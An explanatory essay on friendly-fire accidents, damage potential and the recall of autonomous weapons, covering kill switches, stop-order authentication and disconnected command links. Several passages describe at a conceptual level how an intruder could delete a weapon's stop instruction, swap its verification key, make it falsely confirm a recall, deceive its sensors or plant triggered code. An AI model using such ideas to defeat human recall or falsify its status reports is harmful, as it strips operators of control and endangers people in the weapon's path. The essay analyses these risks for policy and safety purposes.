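The two shootdowns made up 18 per cent of the Patriot's 11 engagements during the invasion, a rate that Army investigators called unacceptable. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, or individual flights, so the rate per friendly flight was much lower, at one shootdown for every 20,500.

Both figures are correct, and they differ because there were so few enemy missiles. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites the task force's count of nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days that Patriot batteries might have been expected to counter. The task force put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at about 4,000 to one. At that ratio, a system that mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would have produced about four false alarms over the whole campaign, nearly half the number of real attacks.

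There could have been many more, because one flight can pass several batteries and each may have to identify it again. With 60 batteries deployed, the task force estimated that there were millions of times when a Patriot might observe a friendly aircraft. At one error in 10,000, each million observations would produce 100 errors. Scharre uses the same error rate to warn that a weapon that tested as 99.99 per cent safe could still cause hundreds of friendly-fire incidents in a major campaign.

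People also make such mistakes without automation. A 2018 study from CNA found that friendly fire accounted for 17 per cent of American casualties in major combat operations in Iraq in 2003. The relevant comparison for an autonomous weapon is therefore human soldiers, not a weapon that never makes mistakes.

### What the accidents show about hacking

The shootdowns were accidents, and neither the British board's list of causes nor Scharre's account of the two cases mentions a cyberattack. But missing codes, a silent transponder, an overly broad description of the enemy and a false missile track on a screen were enough to kill three allied airmen. Someone with the right access could create any of these conditions deliberately, and the result might look like another accident.

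The Tornado was lost because several safeguards failed at once. The classification criteria and the training already had weak points, and codes were already missing, so an attacker who knew this would only have had to disable the Tornado's transponder rather than defeat every safeguard. But learning this would have required detailed knowledge of that particular battery on that night.

The accidents don't show whether an enemy could have gained access to a Patriot or a Tornado. They are also a poor guide to how an attack would end. Operators were able to halt the Patriots because the controls still worked and nobody was interfering. An intruder could try to disable the controls first or make the operators' screens look normal. Engineers can also fix the cause of an accident, as they later did with the Patriot, without an opponent looking for a way around the fix.

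Vignard imagines an adversary who turns an autonomous weapon on the forces that deployed it, or on their allies. The military might then ground every weapon of that class while investigators worked out whether the cause was a malfunction, human error or an attack. Besides the direct harm, one successful attack could keep hundreds of uncompromised weapons out of the war until the investigation ended.

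Vignard cites no real case of friendly fire caused by a cyberattack, and Scharre discusses it only as a risk. A case may still have happened without becoming public, since the military involved would have good reason to keep it secret and might not know the cause.

### Recent identification failures

Militaries still shoot down their own aircraft. In December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement. Both crew members ejected safely.

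On March 1, 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15s within minutes. Nobody died, but the aircraft had cost nearly a quarter of a billion dollars. Both governments acknowledged that it was friendly fire but did not explain how it happened. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026), published four days later, says most observers suspected a Patriot, while anonymous sources told the *Wall Street Journal* that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible.

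A single broken transponder, as suspected in the Tornado case, does not easily explain the loss of three aircraft. Either all three failed to reply, or something went wrong on the side challenging them. New Lines Magazine raises both possibilities and leaves open whether software, people or both were to blame. If the fault was on the Kuwaiti side, it affected one aircraft after another before anyone stopped the firing. The case is therefore a warning about repeated errors, but it is not evidence about automation or hacking until investigators establish the cause.

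### Damage potential

How far such errors can spread depends on what Scharre calls damage potential, the amount of harm a failing weapon can do before a person can correct it. He lists the factors that determine it:

- the inherent hazard, meaning how destructive the weapon is and what it attacks
- the time between the failure and its correction
- the speed at which the weapon can attack one target after another
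- the amount of ammunition it carries
- the area it can reach

A drone with a pistol and a bomber with 40,000 pounds of bombs may be equally autonomous and equally likely to fail, but the bomber's damage potential is far greater. The definition of damage potential applies whatever caused the failure, so it is useful for comparing accidents with attacks.

As an illustration, Scharre supposes that the HARM, the Harpy and two hypothetical radar-hunting drones all use the same sensor and targeting software, and that the software starts to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

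| Weapon | Freedom to search | Wrong attacks before someone can intervene | What operators can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | About 4.5 minutes, near a radar that a person chose | At most one | Fire no more missiles |
| Harpy loitering munition | More than 2.5 hours over a wide area | At most one | Launch no more, but perhaps not recall those in the air |
| Semi-autonomous drone (hypothetical) | A wide area, but each missile goes to an approved target | One for each mistaken approval | Refuse the next approval |
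| Fully autonomous drone (hypothetical) | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours and thousands of miles | As many as it has missiles | Correct it before its next mission |

The Harpy can stay in the air roughly 33 times as long as the HARM, so it has far more time to come across a wrong target. A faulty HARM endangers only what is in its narrow field of view during a short flight. Either weapon can hit only one target, so the Harpy's longer flight does not make it 33 times as destructive.

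The two drones differ much more. Both search a wide area, so both will encounter wrong targets. If the semi-autonomous drone's controller approves one by mistake, the drone makes one wrong attack, and the controller can learn from it and refuse the next. The fully autonomous drone keeps attacking until it has no missiles left. This is why Scharre calls the risk of autonomous weapons "qualitatively different", even if they make no more mistakes per target than a person does.

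A reusable drone could also start a war by mistake, because a military could send it on patrol during a crisis, before any fighting. A Harpy does not create this danger, because nobody can recover it and launching one already amounts to a decision to attack. Even a reusable drone's attack on a genuine enemy radar could start a war if it came when commanders wanted to hold fire.

A failing weapon can also cause harm without attacking. If it stops responding to commands, its own side may have to keep people and vehicles out of its reach, as if the area were mined. Scharre credits this point to John Borrie, a UNIDIR researcher, and notes that the area could be much larger than a real minefield.

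### A fleet with the same fault

The effect of time becomes clearer with more than one weapon. Suppose a military has 50 autonomous drones in the air, each with four missiles. All the drones begin to mistake friendly vehicles for enemy ones at the same moment. Each drone makes its first wrong attack ten minutes later and another every ten minutes after that.

The number of wrong attacks is the number of drones multiplied by the attacks each has had time to make, up to four. A stop order that takes effect within the first ten minutes prevents every attack. If operators stop the fleet after 20 minutes, the 50 drones have each attacked twice, for a total of 100 wrong attacks. After 40 minutes, the drones have made all 200 possible attacks, so a later order prevents nothing.

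If a person had to approve each attack, and all controllers stopped approving as soon as they heard of the first mistake, the total could be as low as one. It could also be 50, if each drone had its own controller and each controller approved one wrong target before the news spread. Approval reduces the damage only if people quickly share what they learn and are willing to distrust the system.

The example is a worst case because it assumes that every drone is faulty and always has friendly forces within range. In practice, some drones might be over empty ground, some missiles would miss, and friendly forces would move, take cover or shoot back, as the F-16 pilot did. But the example leaves out any attempt by an attacker to prolong the failure. If the attacker could delay the stop order from the 20th minute to the 40th, the number of wrong attacks would double without any change to the drones.

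### Why a shared flaw makes weapons fail together

Fifty weapons that run identical software could all fail at once because they share the same flaws. Human soldiers are unlikely to fail this way. They differ in training, temperament and what they notice, so thousands of them will almost never make exactly the same mistake. Scharre regards this variety as a natural protection against mass failure.

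A shared flaw has no effect until something triggers it, and the weapons fail together only if they encounter the trigger together. Scharre mentions eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific. When they crossed the international date line, all their onboard computer systems shut down, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Testing had not revealed that crossing the line would affect the software, although everyone involved knew the line existed.

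Accidental triggers often affect weapons at different times, so the first failure serves as a warning. After the loss of the Tornado, the Army put its other Patriots on standby. An attacker can avoid giving that warning by choosing a trigger that reaches every weapon at once, such as a date or a radio signal, and by waiting until the weapons are in the air and close to friendly forces. The fleet example is implausible as an accident but closer to what a capable attacker would plan.

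Safeguards that seem independent can also fail for a common reason, which engineers call a common-mode failure. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut off the outside electricity supply, and the tsunami it caused then flooded 12 of the plant's 13 backup generators. The Tornado case may have involved a smaller common-mode failure. The Patriot battery was missing communications equipment, so its crew lacked a wider view of the airspace. The British board believed that poor communications might also have made it harder to obtain the Mode 1 codes. An attacker who cut one link could therefore weaken two safeguards.

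Vignard adds that a flaw shared by autonomous weapons might go unnoticed for longer than one in older weapons, because operators are further from the weapon and interact with it less. The longer a weapon stays out of contact, the more time an enemy has to find and exploit the flaw.

Militaries could reduce the danger by buying weapons with different software, so that one flaw would affect only part of the fleet. In the example above, if only half the drones had the flaw, the worst case would fall from 200 wrong attacks to 100. But Vignard warns that variety can also cause friendly fire, because weapons from different suppliers may react to each other in ways that nobody foresaw, even when each follows its own rules correctly. Testing every combination is difficult, slow and expensive.

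The American military already has trouble making its systems work together. According to a 2017 CNA study, this increases the risk of friendly fire and civilian casualties, and the problem could be even greater with autonomous systems. The Tornado case shows why compatibility matters, because the battery that fired did not have Mode 1, the code that every coalition aircraft used. A fleet with varied software is harder to compromise all at once, but its members may be worse at recognising each other. Vignard describes this as a balance to be struck but does not say where it lies.

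### Is the risk low in practice?

Lewis's paper for CNA is the most direct challenge to fears about autonomous weapons. Lewis concludes that the problems people commonly fear pose a low real risk of civilian casualties and friendly fire. The paper covers four concerns: that AI will destroy the world, that autonomous weapons are unlawful, that nobody will be accountable for them, and that they cannot tell combatants from civilians. Lewis argues that these concerns either assume a kind of AI that does not exist or ignore how militaries use weapons.

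Hacking and shared flaws are not among the four. The same paper also lists friendly fire and attacks on civilians among the "serious and immediate risks" of military AI, so its argument, though relevant to the dangers described here, does not show that they are small.

Lewis's main point is that a weapon's effects depend on decisions people make before anyone fires it. Testers approve it, planners choose where to use it, and commanders issue rules of engagement. Each of these steps is a chance to prevent a mistake. In Afghanistan, General Stanley McChrystal reduced civilian casualties from international forces by changing how his staff planned operations, so that soldiers would need fewer heavy weapons and have fewer decisions to make under fire. By the same logic, a commander who sends autonomous weapons only where there are no friendly forces limits the damage they can do if someone compromises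 them.

But the Patriot batteries were also part of a larger process. The British board listed rules of engagement, crew training, flight routes and airspace planning among the factors that contributed to the loss of the Tornado. These safeguards were meant to catch mistakes, and all of them failed to catch this one. Most of them are also applied before launch. If an intruder alters a weapon after testers have approved it, their approval no longer covers the software it is running, and a planner's choice of area does not help if the weapon leaves that area. Lewis himself warns that autonomous weapons may have fewer opportunities to communicate, so mistakes that people would normally notice and correct over time may persist.

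Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control. He objects that the rare failure could be catastrophic, and that nobody can say with confidence how rare it is. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100, while its managers put it at about one in 100,000. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, fewer than 100 flights later, which suggests that the engineers were closer.

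Sustained effort can make dangerous machines much safer. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, then introduced a strict safety programme called SUBSAFE. By 2003 it had lost only one more, and that submarine had not been certified under the programme. Scharre doubts that many militaries could apply the same discipline to all their autonomous weapons. SUBSAFE was also designed to prevent accidents, whereas an enemy would deliberately search a weapon's software for cases that engineers had not tested. The failure rate that engineers measure in ordinary testing may therefore be a poor guide to how the weapon will behave under attack.

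## What has to work for a weapon to be recalled after launch?

A stop order can limit the damage from a failing weapon, but the attack continues if any of six steps fails. Someone has to notice that the attack should not go ahead, and someone with authority has to decide to stop it. An operator has to send the order, the signal has to reach the weapon, and the weapon has to accept it as genuine. The weapon then has to obey before it strikes, by returning to base, flying elsewhere, disarming or destroying itself.

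### Reasons for recall

Commanders may want to recall a weapon because it has been hijacked, but they also have more ordinary reasons. The weapon may malfunction, as a Patriot battery did in 2003 before its operators halted it. Planners may have picked the wrong target. Civilians may walk into the area, or a government may agree to a ceasefire or change its mind about a target it has approved.

In late March 1999, early in NATO's 79-day air war against Yugoslavia, the alliance's commander turned back two bombers on their way to a television station. In April two missiles aimed at a bridge hit a passenger train, and in May a bomb hit the Chinese embassy because planners had the wrong coordinates. None of these cases involved hacking, so giving up recall has a serious drawback even for a weapon that no enemy can hack.

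The reason for a recall affects how likely it is to succeed. After a ceasefire, the weapon is working normally and will carry out any order that reaches it. After a malfunction, the fault may also have damaged the part that carries out orders. If an attacker has altered the weapon's software, carrying out the order is the least certain step in the recall.

What a recalled weapon should do depends on whether it has been compromised and whether it is reusable. An uncompromised drone can fly home after a ceasefire, but a compromised one should not, because that would bring it closer to the people who launched it. Recalling a single-use weapon such as the Harpy would mean crashing it or blowing it up, and someone would have to choose a safe place for that.

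### A worked example

Suppose a supervised autonomous weapon is five minutes from attacking when a bus full of civilians enters the target area. The times below are invented.

| Step | What has to happen | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Someone sees the bus and realises what it means | 90 seconds |
| Decide | An officer with authority calls off the attack | 120 seconds |
| Send | The operator selects the right weapon and transmits the order | 15 seconds |
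| Arrive | The signal gets through to the weapon's receiver | 5 seconds |
| Accept | The weapon's software checks that the order is genuine | 1 second |
| Obey | The weapon turns away | 20 seconds |

The steps take 251 seconds in total, which leaves 49 seconds to spare. People account for about nine-tenths of the total, so a faster radio would barely help. If the officer needed one more minute to decide, the recall would come 11 seconds too late, even though every step had worked.

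Each step may also fail outright. If each of the six steps has an independent 95 per cent chance of working, they all work about 74 per cent of the time (0.95⁶), and the weapon attacks anyway about one time in four. Making any one step perfect raises the total only to 77 per cent. For the recall to be 95 per cent reliable, each step would have to work more than 99 per cent of the time.

An enemy can prevent most recalls by attacking just one of the six steps. If jamming cuts the chance that the signal arrives from 95 to 20 per cent, the chance of a successful recall falls to about 15 per cent. Repeating the order helps against random interference, since two independent attempts, each with a 95 per cent chance of arriving, would both fail only once in 400 times, but it does not help if the jammer is still on.

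When many weapons are in the air, the step that fails determines whether all of them carry on or only some. Suppose operators try to recall 50 weapons with a single order. Noticing, deciding and sending happen once for the whole group, and there is a 14 per cent chance that one of those steps fails and all 50 weapons carry on. If the order goes out, each weapon has an 86 per cent chance of receiving, accepting and obeying it, so on average about seven will still attack.

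### Noticing the mistake

An operator can't recall a weapon if nobody knows anything is wrong. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an essay by a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, describes the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and a review failed to catch the error. The satellite-guided bomb killed three journalists and injured more than 20 people. A recall function would have made no difference, because the people who could have used it believed the bomb was going to the right place.

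In other cases, someone has the necessary information but can't stop the attack themselves. In 1994, American F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq after mistaking them for Iraqi ones, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on an American radar aircraft had given the helicopters permission to enter the area, but another controller on the same aircraft, who was talking to the F-15 pilots, did not know this. The pilots had a working radio and could have held their fire.

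Scharre points out that people supervising a machine may not realise it is failing until it has done something wrong. For a weapon, the first sign may be a wrong attack. Recall can then only prevent further damage, which helps if the weapon has several missiles left but is useless if it destroyed itself in the attack.

Even after operators see that something is wrong, they may misunderstand it. Scharre gives the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot had switched off. Within 11 seconds the pilots recognised that they had lost their airspeed readings, and the aircraft was still flying normally. They then misread its behaviour and put it into a stall, and all 228 people on board died. The operator of a distant weapon has less information than a pilot in the cockpit.

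### Deciding to stop, and getting through

In March 1999, two F-117s, American stealth bombers with a pilot on board, left Italy to bomb the headquarters of Serbian state television in Belgrade, where Western journalists worked every day. They were minutes from the building when General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, called off the attack and they turned back, according to Sloyan (1999) in *Close Call*, an article in the *American Journalism Review*.

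The flight took three hours, which left time to argue over the strike. Accounts of why it was called off conflict. Air Force officials said that Tom Johnson, the president of CNN, had learned of the raid and confronted the US defence secretary and the country's top general, Hugh Shelton, while the aircraft were in the air. A White House official said the strike was called off because the leak to Johnson had breached security. Shelton's aides said that the French president, Jacques Chirac, had vetoed it. Clark blamed unnamed lawyers.

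Shelton's aides added that Clark had launched the bombers hoping to prompt Chirac to approve the attack. If so, the ability to recall the aircraft had made it easier to launch them too early, because a commander who could not recall a weapon would have a stronger reason to settle such disagreements first. Once the bombers were in the air without approval, preventing an unauthorised attack depended on a radio message getting through.

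The recall order nearly failed to reach the F-117s because they had pulled in their antennas to make themselves harder for radar to detect. A Pentagon spokesman, Kenneth Bacon, compared reaching them to contacting a submerged submarine. The aircraft's own stealth made them hard to reach, even without enemy jamming. Designers of a stealthy autonomous weapon would face a similar problem, since its antenna and any signal it transmits can make it easier to detect. They could have the weapon receive signals without transmitting, but its operators would then not know whether the order had arrived.

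NATO bombed the television headquarters a month later. Amnesty International (2021) puts the number of civilians killed at 16, while Sloyan reported that ten technicians and engineers died. Serbian staff were among the dead, but no Western journalists were killed, because the recall had left time for Bacon to warn them away and for them to leave.

### Recognising a genuine order

An enemy can easily switch off a weapon that obeys any stop order. David Danks, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University interviewed in Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, expects an adversary to try very hard to press any off button. Designers therefore make the weapon check that a stop order comes from its own side.

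A strict check creates a different danger, because the weapon may reject a genuine order from its operators. Their secret key may be out of date, for instance, or the weapon may have received the wrong one before launch. Such errors happen in war, as when the Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had no codes loaded for one of its identification modes.

People may die if a weapon rejects a genuine stop order, whereas accepting a false one usually means the military loses one attack. A designer might therefore decide to protect stop commands differently from orders to attack. How much proof to require also depends on the weapon's job, since people are exposed to incoming missiles if an enemy can switch off an air defence weapon.

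### Turning away in time

The AGM-130 shows how one person can handle most of a recall. This American rocket-powered missile had a 2,000-pound warhead and a camera in its nose. The camera sent pictures over a data link to the F-15E that had fired the missile, and the weapons officer in the aircraft could steer it towards a new target or away from the old one. The officer could notice a problem and send a correction without waiting for headquarters.

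Doke reported on the missile for *Flight International* during the Kosovo campaign. Officials told Doke that the officer could redirect it until a late "terminal phase", when the target's features became clearer. One F-15E weapons officer said the missile was not easy to use and took regular practice. It had a range of about 47 miles, which it would cover in less than five minutes at roughly 600 miles an hour.

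A weapon can have everything that recall requires and still hit people it should have avoided. On April 12, 1999, an F-15E fired two AGM-130 missiles at a railway bridge near Grdelica in southern Serbia. The missiles had cameras and a data link, and the aircraft carried a trained operator, but both missiles hit a passenger train that was crossing the bridge. Amnesty International counts 12 civilians killed, and other estimates are higher.

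The camera's picture improves as the missile nears its target, but the crew has less time to use it. According to the *Technology and Society* essay, even someone paying full attention takes about half a second to act after seeing a problem. A missile flying at 600 miles an hour travels 440 feet in that time. The author also notes that the crew may be under great stress and watching for enemy missiles at the same moment.

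The missile then needs enough time to turn. To move its point of impact sideways by a distance *d* in the remaining time *t*, it needs a sideways acceleration of about 2*d*/*t*². Moving the impact point by 100 metres with five seconds left takes 8 metres per second squared, a little less than the acceleration of gravity. With one second left, the same change takes 200 metres per second squared, or about 20 times gravity. This calculation ignores delays in the controls, so the last moment when a recall can work is earlier than calculated.

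A recalled missile also has to come down somewhere. In the last few seconds of flight, an operator can only choose among places close to the original target, some of which may be just as crowded.

### Weapons that nobody can call back

Many weapons have no command link after launch. CNAS (2021) traces these "fire-and-forget" weapons back to the Second World War. The US Navy used a radar-guided glide bomb against ships in 1945, and the AIM-9, a heat-seeking air-to-air missile, first saw combat in 1958. Such weapons let a pilot leave once the missile has locked on to its target. The *Technology and Society* essay gives a first-hand account of doing this with a radar-guided missile, then flying out of range of the enemy's missiles.

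Some fire-and-forget weapons are even harder to recall because they split up. A carrier releases several smaller munitions over a group of targets, and each then selects a target. Even if the carrier could receive a stop order, an order that came after the release would have to reach every munition.

By the time of the Kosovo war, the US Air Force was moving from weapons that a person steers to weapons that guide themselves. Kosan (2001), who had tested weapons on the F-15E, warned in *United States Air Force Precision Engagement against Mobile Targets* that this shift would make American air power less flexible. His main concern was moving targets near civilians, a problem that Serbian forces had exploited in Kosovo by mixing with refugees. Kosan called the self-guiding weapons autonomous, but many of them, including satellite-guided bombs, are semi-autonomous. He also accepted that the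 steered weapons of his day had only a limited ability to spare civilians.

The Air Force retired the AGM-130 in 2013. Engineers had proposed a version that would find its target with a laser radar and have no data link. This would have reduced the crew's work and left the enemy no link to interfere with, but nobody could have steered the weapon away from a train after launch.

The *Technology and Society* essay argues that losing this ability matters less than it seems, because people exercise the most meaningful control when they approve a target beforehand, with time to study it and consult lawyers. A last-second decision under pressure invites mistakes. Its example is the Tomahawk cruise missile, which can fly more than 1,000 miles and hit a well-mapped building more accurately than a pilot could.

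That argument is strongest for a fixed military target with nobody else nearby. But it assumes that the approval was right and will stay right until the missile arrives. The approval was wrong in the case of the Chinese embassy. Better checks before launch cannot detect changes that happen during the flight. A Tomahawk takes about two hours to fly 1,000 miles, long enough for a ceasefire to begin or for refugees to take shelter in the building.

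It is weaker still for an autonomous weapon, because nobody has approved the particular target it will attack. The author recognises this difference and would allow such weapons against moving or unexpected targets only if testing showed that the weapons respond to new events better than people do. Danks also wants a person to decide, before the mission starts, whether it should go ahead, because recall may be impossible afterwards. He points out that this is difficult with loitering weapons, which can stay in the air for a long time with nobody watching them.

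A person may still be able to recall a weapon that can attack without human help. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) discusses weapons that can dive at a target without further human intervention, including the Russian KUB-BLA, a loitering munition that Russian forces allegedly used in Ukraine, and the Turkish Kargu-2, a drone that reportedly attacked autonomously in Libya. To judge an abort function on such a weapon, a commander would need to know whether the link still works during the final dive and how late an order can arrive and still take effect. An abort function that works only while the weapon is circling would not protect someone who runs into the target area during the dive.

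### The limits of a software kill switch

A kill switch is a command that shuts a machine down, whatever it is doing. Scharre wrote in *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* (Defense One, 2015) that a kill switch can stop a weapon only while the communications link works and the weapon still responds to software commands.

The first condition can fail for innocent reasons as well as through jamming. The second is harder to guarantee, because on many machines the software that carries out the stop command runs on the same computer as all the other software. An intruder who can change the weapon's targets may also be able to delete its instruction to stop. An intruder could also replace the key that the weapon uses to check orders, so that it rejects its real operators' commands as forgeries.

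The intruder may not have to stay connected either. Scharre explains that to hijack a remotely piloted aircraft, an attacker has to reproduce its controls and fly it. With a more autonomous weapon, the attacker may only need to change its general orders and let it carry them out. If the attacker has already disconnected, the weapon's operators cannot regain control by cutting off the attacker's signal.

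Other kinds of compromise leave the kill switch intact. A weapon that has received a false satellite signal may be in the wrong place, but it can still respond to an order to stop. So can a weapon that misidentifies a bus as a tank because someone tampered with its training data. Recall is therefore a better defence against deception than against an intruder who controls the weapon's software. Operators may not know which kind of attack they are facing when they send the order.

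An intruder could also make the weapon report that it has obeyed a recall order when it has not. The weapon's replies usually come from its own computer, so altered software can confirm the recall and send false positions that show the weapon flying home. If the intruder is in the control terminal instead, as GAO's testers were, the operators' screens may be just as unreliable.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shows how much trouble a misleading display can cause, even without an attacker. According to Scharre, a pressure valve opened as designed but then failed to close, and its indicator light failed too. Cooling water was escaping from the reactor, but the operators did not discover that the valve was stuck open until two hours and 20 minutes into the accident. The control room had some 2,000 alarms. The operators could not tell which instruments to trust, and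 some of the steps they took turned out to be wrong.

A false report that a recall has worked can be more dangerous than no reply. Operators who hear nothing can warn people in the area, move their own troops and prepare to shoot the weapon down, but if it appears to have turned back, they may cancel those precautions and let friendly forces move into its path. To check the report, they would need evidence that does not pass through the weapon's computer, such as a radar track or video from another aircraft. Operators may have neither for a small drone flying low behind enemy lines, and may have to rely on the drone's own report.

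## What does cutting the communication link prevent, and what does it leave open?

If operators can't be sure that a recall order will arrive, or that the weapon's reply is true, the command link may help an enemy more than it helps them. A military could then build the weapon without a link, or switch the link off at launch. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) write in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, a paper on autonomy in nuclear forces, that cutting an uncrewed vehicle's links and making it fully autonomous would close some routes for intruders but not all, and that its owners could no longer call it back. Whether this is worth doing depends largely on how long the weapon stays out.

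### The case for disconnection

Cutting the link removes a route of attack completely, while encryption only makes it harder to use. Encryption protects a link as long as the keys stay secret, the programmers make no serious mistakes and nobody breaks into the operators' terminals. If weapons already in the air cannot receive orders, an enemy gains no control over them by taking over a terminal, as the Pentagon's testers did, or by stealing the keys. Someone who planted code at a factory also cannot send it new instructions if the battle turns out differently from what they expected.

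A weapon without a link is also harder to find. Mind Matters, a commentary site on artificial intelligence, points out that an enemy can detect friendly control signals. A drone that sends back video may reveal its own position, and an operator who transmits orders may reveal the position of the control station and the people in it.

Jamming the command link has no effect on a weapon that operates without orders. But most drones in Ukraine need a continuous connection to a pilot, which CSIS calls the "one critical weakness" of today's uncrewed systems. Vignard notes that some people see jamming as an argument for more autonomy, because autonomous weapons would make a military's arsenal more resilient.

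The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, reported in 2025 on the Tyuvik, a Russian drone whose autopilot can reportedly work under jamming without satellite navigation or contact with its pilot. Russian drone experts claimed that it compares its surroundings with maps stored on board. But the institute found that both armies had trouble with drones that relied on machine learning in 2024 and early 2025. They focused on fibre-optic drones instead, preferring at that stage a link that jammers could not block to no link at all. By late 2025, however, Russia's V2U drone no longer carried the equipment for outside contact.

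*Post-Westgate SWAT* (2014), a monograph on military robots, proposes "isolation policies" for autonomous fighting robots. The first would prohibit any provision for using, resetting or controlling the robots remotely over mainstream networks. Another would reduce or end their reliance on data links that run over infrastructure an enemy can degrade. The policies mainly concern publicly accessible networks, so a weapon with a separate military link might still comply with the first rule.

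### The American missiles without a destruct command

The US Air Force faced a similar choice over nuclear missiles during the Cold War. Missiles on test flights usually carried explosives that a controller could set off by radio if the missile flew off course. Strategic Air Command, which ran the country's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, refused to put such a device on operational missiles. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes the writer Eric Schlosser, who says the command worried that the Soviets might find a way to detonate all the missiles in midflight. General Power, who led the command, said that the very existence of a recall or self-destruct mechanism would allow people with inside knowledge to "dud" the weapon.

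Power feared that an enemy would use a genuine safety feature to disarm the United States, without needing to steer a missile or change its target. The argument is much stronger for nuclear missiles than for most autonomous weapons, because a country that lost all its missiles at once might be unable to retaliate, while a false stop order to 50 drones would prevent 50 attacks.

Frankel (1990), in *Aborting unauthorized launches of nuclear-armed ballistic missiles through postlaunch destruction*, disputed the argument even for nuclear missiles. Frankel argued that a country could secure a destruct system against another country's attempts to destroy its authorised launches, and that the system would then add a safeguard against accidental and unauthorised launches.

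The disagreement is about how much proof of security to demand before giving missiles a link that can stop them after launch. For Strategic Air Command, the possibility that the Soviets could break into the link was enough reason to refuse it. Frankel's proposal requires confidence that the protection will hold against an enemy with years to study it, which testing alone can't establish. But leaving out the link is also a risk, because nobody could then stop a missile launched by accident.

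### Which routes stay open

The table assumes the military has cut only the command link. The weapon may still use satellite navigation, and engineers had access to it before launch.

| Attack route | After the link is cut | Effect on detection |
|---|---|---|
| Forged orders by radio | Stopped | None needed |
| Orders from a captured control terminal | Stopped once the weapon is in the air | None needed |
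| Jamming of the command link | Stopped | None needed |
| Tracking the weapon by its transmissions | Mostly stopped, unless its radar or other radios transmit | Little change |
| Planted code that waits for a signal | Stopped if the command link was its only way to receive one | Little change |
| Planted code with a built-in trigger | Open | Harder, because the weapon sends no status reports |
| False navigation signals | Open if the weapon uses satellite navigation | Harder, because nobody sees it leave its route |
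| Deceived sensors | Open | Harder, because nobody can compare the picture with the software's label |
| Tampered training data | Open | Harder, because nobody may see the first wrong attack |
| Behavioural hacking | Open | Harder, because nobody sees the weapon following decoys |

With the link cut, an attack can still start before launch or through something the weapon must observe to work. Horowitz and colleagues point out that even an "off network" system is vulnerable, since an adversary could get physical access to it or plant malicious code through the software that ground crews use for maintenance. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automated nuclear systems, makes the same point with the Stuxnet attack on Iran's Natanz facility, which happened even though the facility was kept off the internet.

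Natanz is a better comparison for a weapon in storage than for one in flight, because an attacker has to finish this kind of tampering before launch. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, reported that one weapon in GAO's audit kept out remote users but not "insiders and near-siders", and that example also fits a weapon in storage better.

Attackers who can no longer use the link have more reason to deceive the weapon's sensors. In their 2026 conference paper *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare*, Wilson and Donnelly write that cyber operations increasingly target what autonomous drones perceive. Their example is a visual pattern on or near a vehicle, a military version of the tape on the stop sign. They present this as something adversaries already do, but the evidence they cite for it is technical research, not an incident at the front.

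A designer can close more of the routes in the table by removing more of the weapon's inputs, but the weapon then relies more on those that remain. Wilson and Donnelly describe the KUB-10M, a newer version of the Russian KUB loitering munition, which guides itself entirely by optical sensors. This makes it less vulnerable to jamming of satellite navigation, but if someone deceives the sensors, the weapon has no satellite position to check them against.

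Danks, the philosopher who expects enemies to press any off button, doubts that better computer security can solve this problem. He says in the Increment interview that however much developers harden a weapon, there will almost certainly still be ways to trick it. They can only try to make the tricks too difficult to be worth an enemy's effort.

Cutting the link makes these tricks harder to notice because the operator can no longer monitor the weapon. A person watching the video might see that the "tank" is a bus, or that the coastline is on the wrong side. But they might also miss these signs, just as the operators in GAO's audit often missed the testers.

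Switching the link off for only part of the mission creates a different weakness. A 2026 article from the Modern War Institute, at the US military academy at West Point, discusses a weapon that limits its own permission to attack when its sensors or communications deteriorate. If the link briefly returns or one clean position update arrives, badly designed software may immediately restore full permission. An enemy can manipulate that recovery. A false satellite signal could supply the position update, so the danger does not depend entirely on the command link.

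### The problem of silent weapons

Vignard's 2017 paper for UNIDIR raises three concerns about weapons that are out of contact. If a weapon operates where communication is impossible, its operators may have no way to know whether it is working correctly or someone has compromised it. The longer it stays out, the more time an adversary has to find and exploit its flaws. If engineers discover a flaw while the weapon is deployed, they may be unable to patch it, recall the weapon or even shut it down safely.

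Vignard poses much of this as questions for governments and does not claim to have measured the danger. The questions apply equally whether an enemy has jammed a weapon's link or its owners have cut it.

If a silent weapon accepts no signals, an attacker cannot probe it through them, however long it stays out. But the attacker can look for flaws in a captured weapon of the same type, then use what they learn to deceive the sensors of the others. An enemy may also find and open a weapon that sits on the seabed or on the ground for months. Time therefore helps an attacker most when the weapon is within physical reach.

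#### A ten-minute flight

A single-use drone might fly for ten minutes to a place with no friendly troops. An attacker who started work at launch would have very little time, since even a team that broke into a system quickly in GAO's audit needed an hour. A successful attack would have to be ready before take-off, and leaving the command link on would not have prevented that preparation.

Patching matters even less. Vignard quotes an estimate that flaws in ordinary computer systems take ten months on average to come to light. If the same is true of drones, and discovery is equally likely at any moment, the chance that someone discovers a given flaw during a ten-minute flight is about one in 44,000. Even if someone did, engineers could not write, test and send a fix before the drone arrived, though they could still fix the drones in storage.

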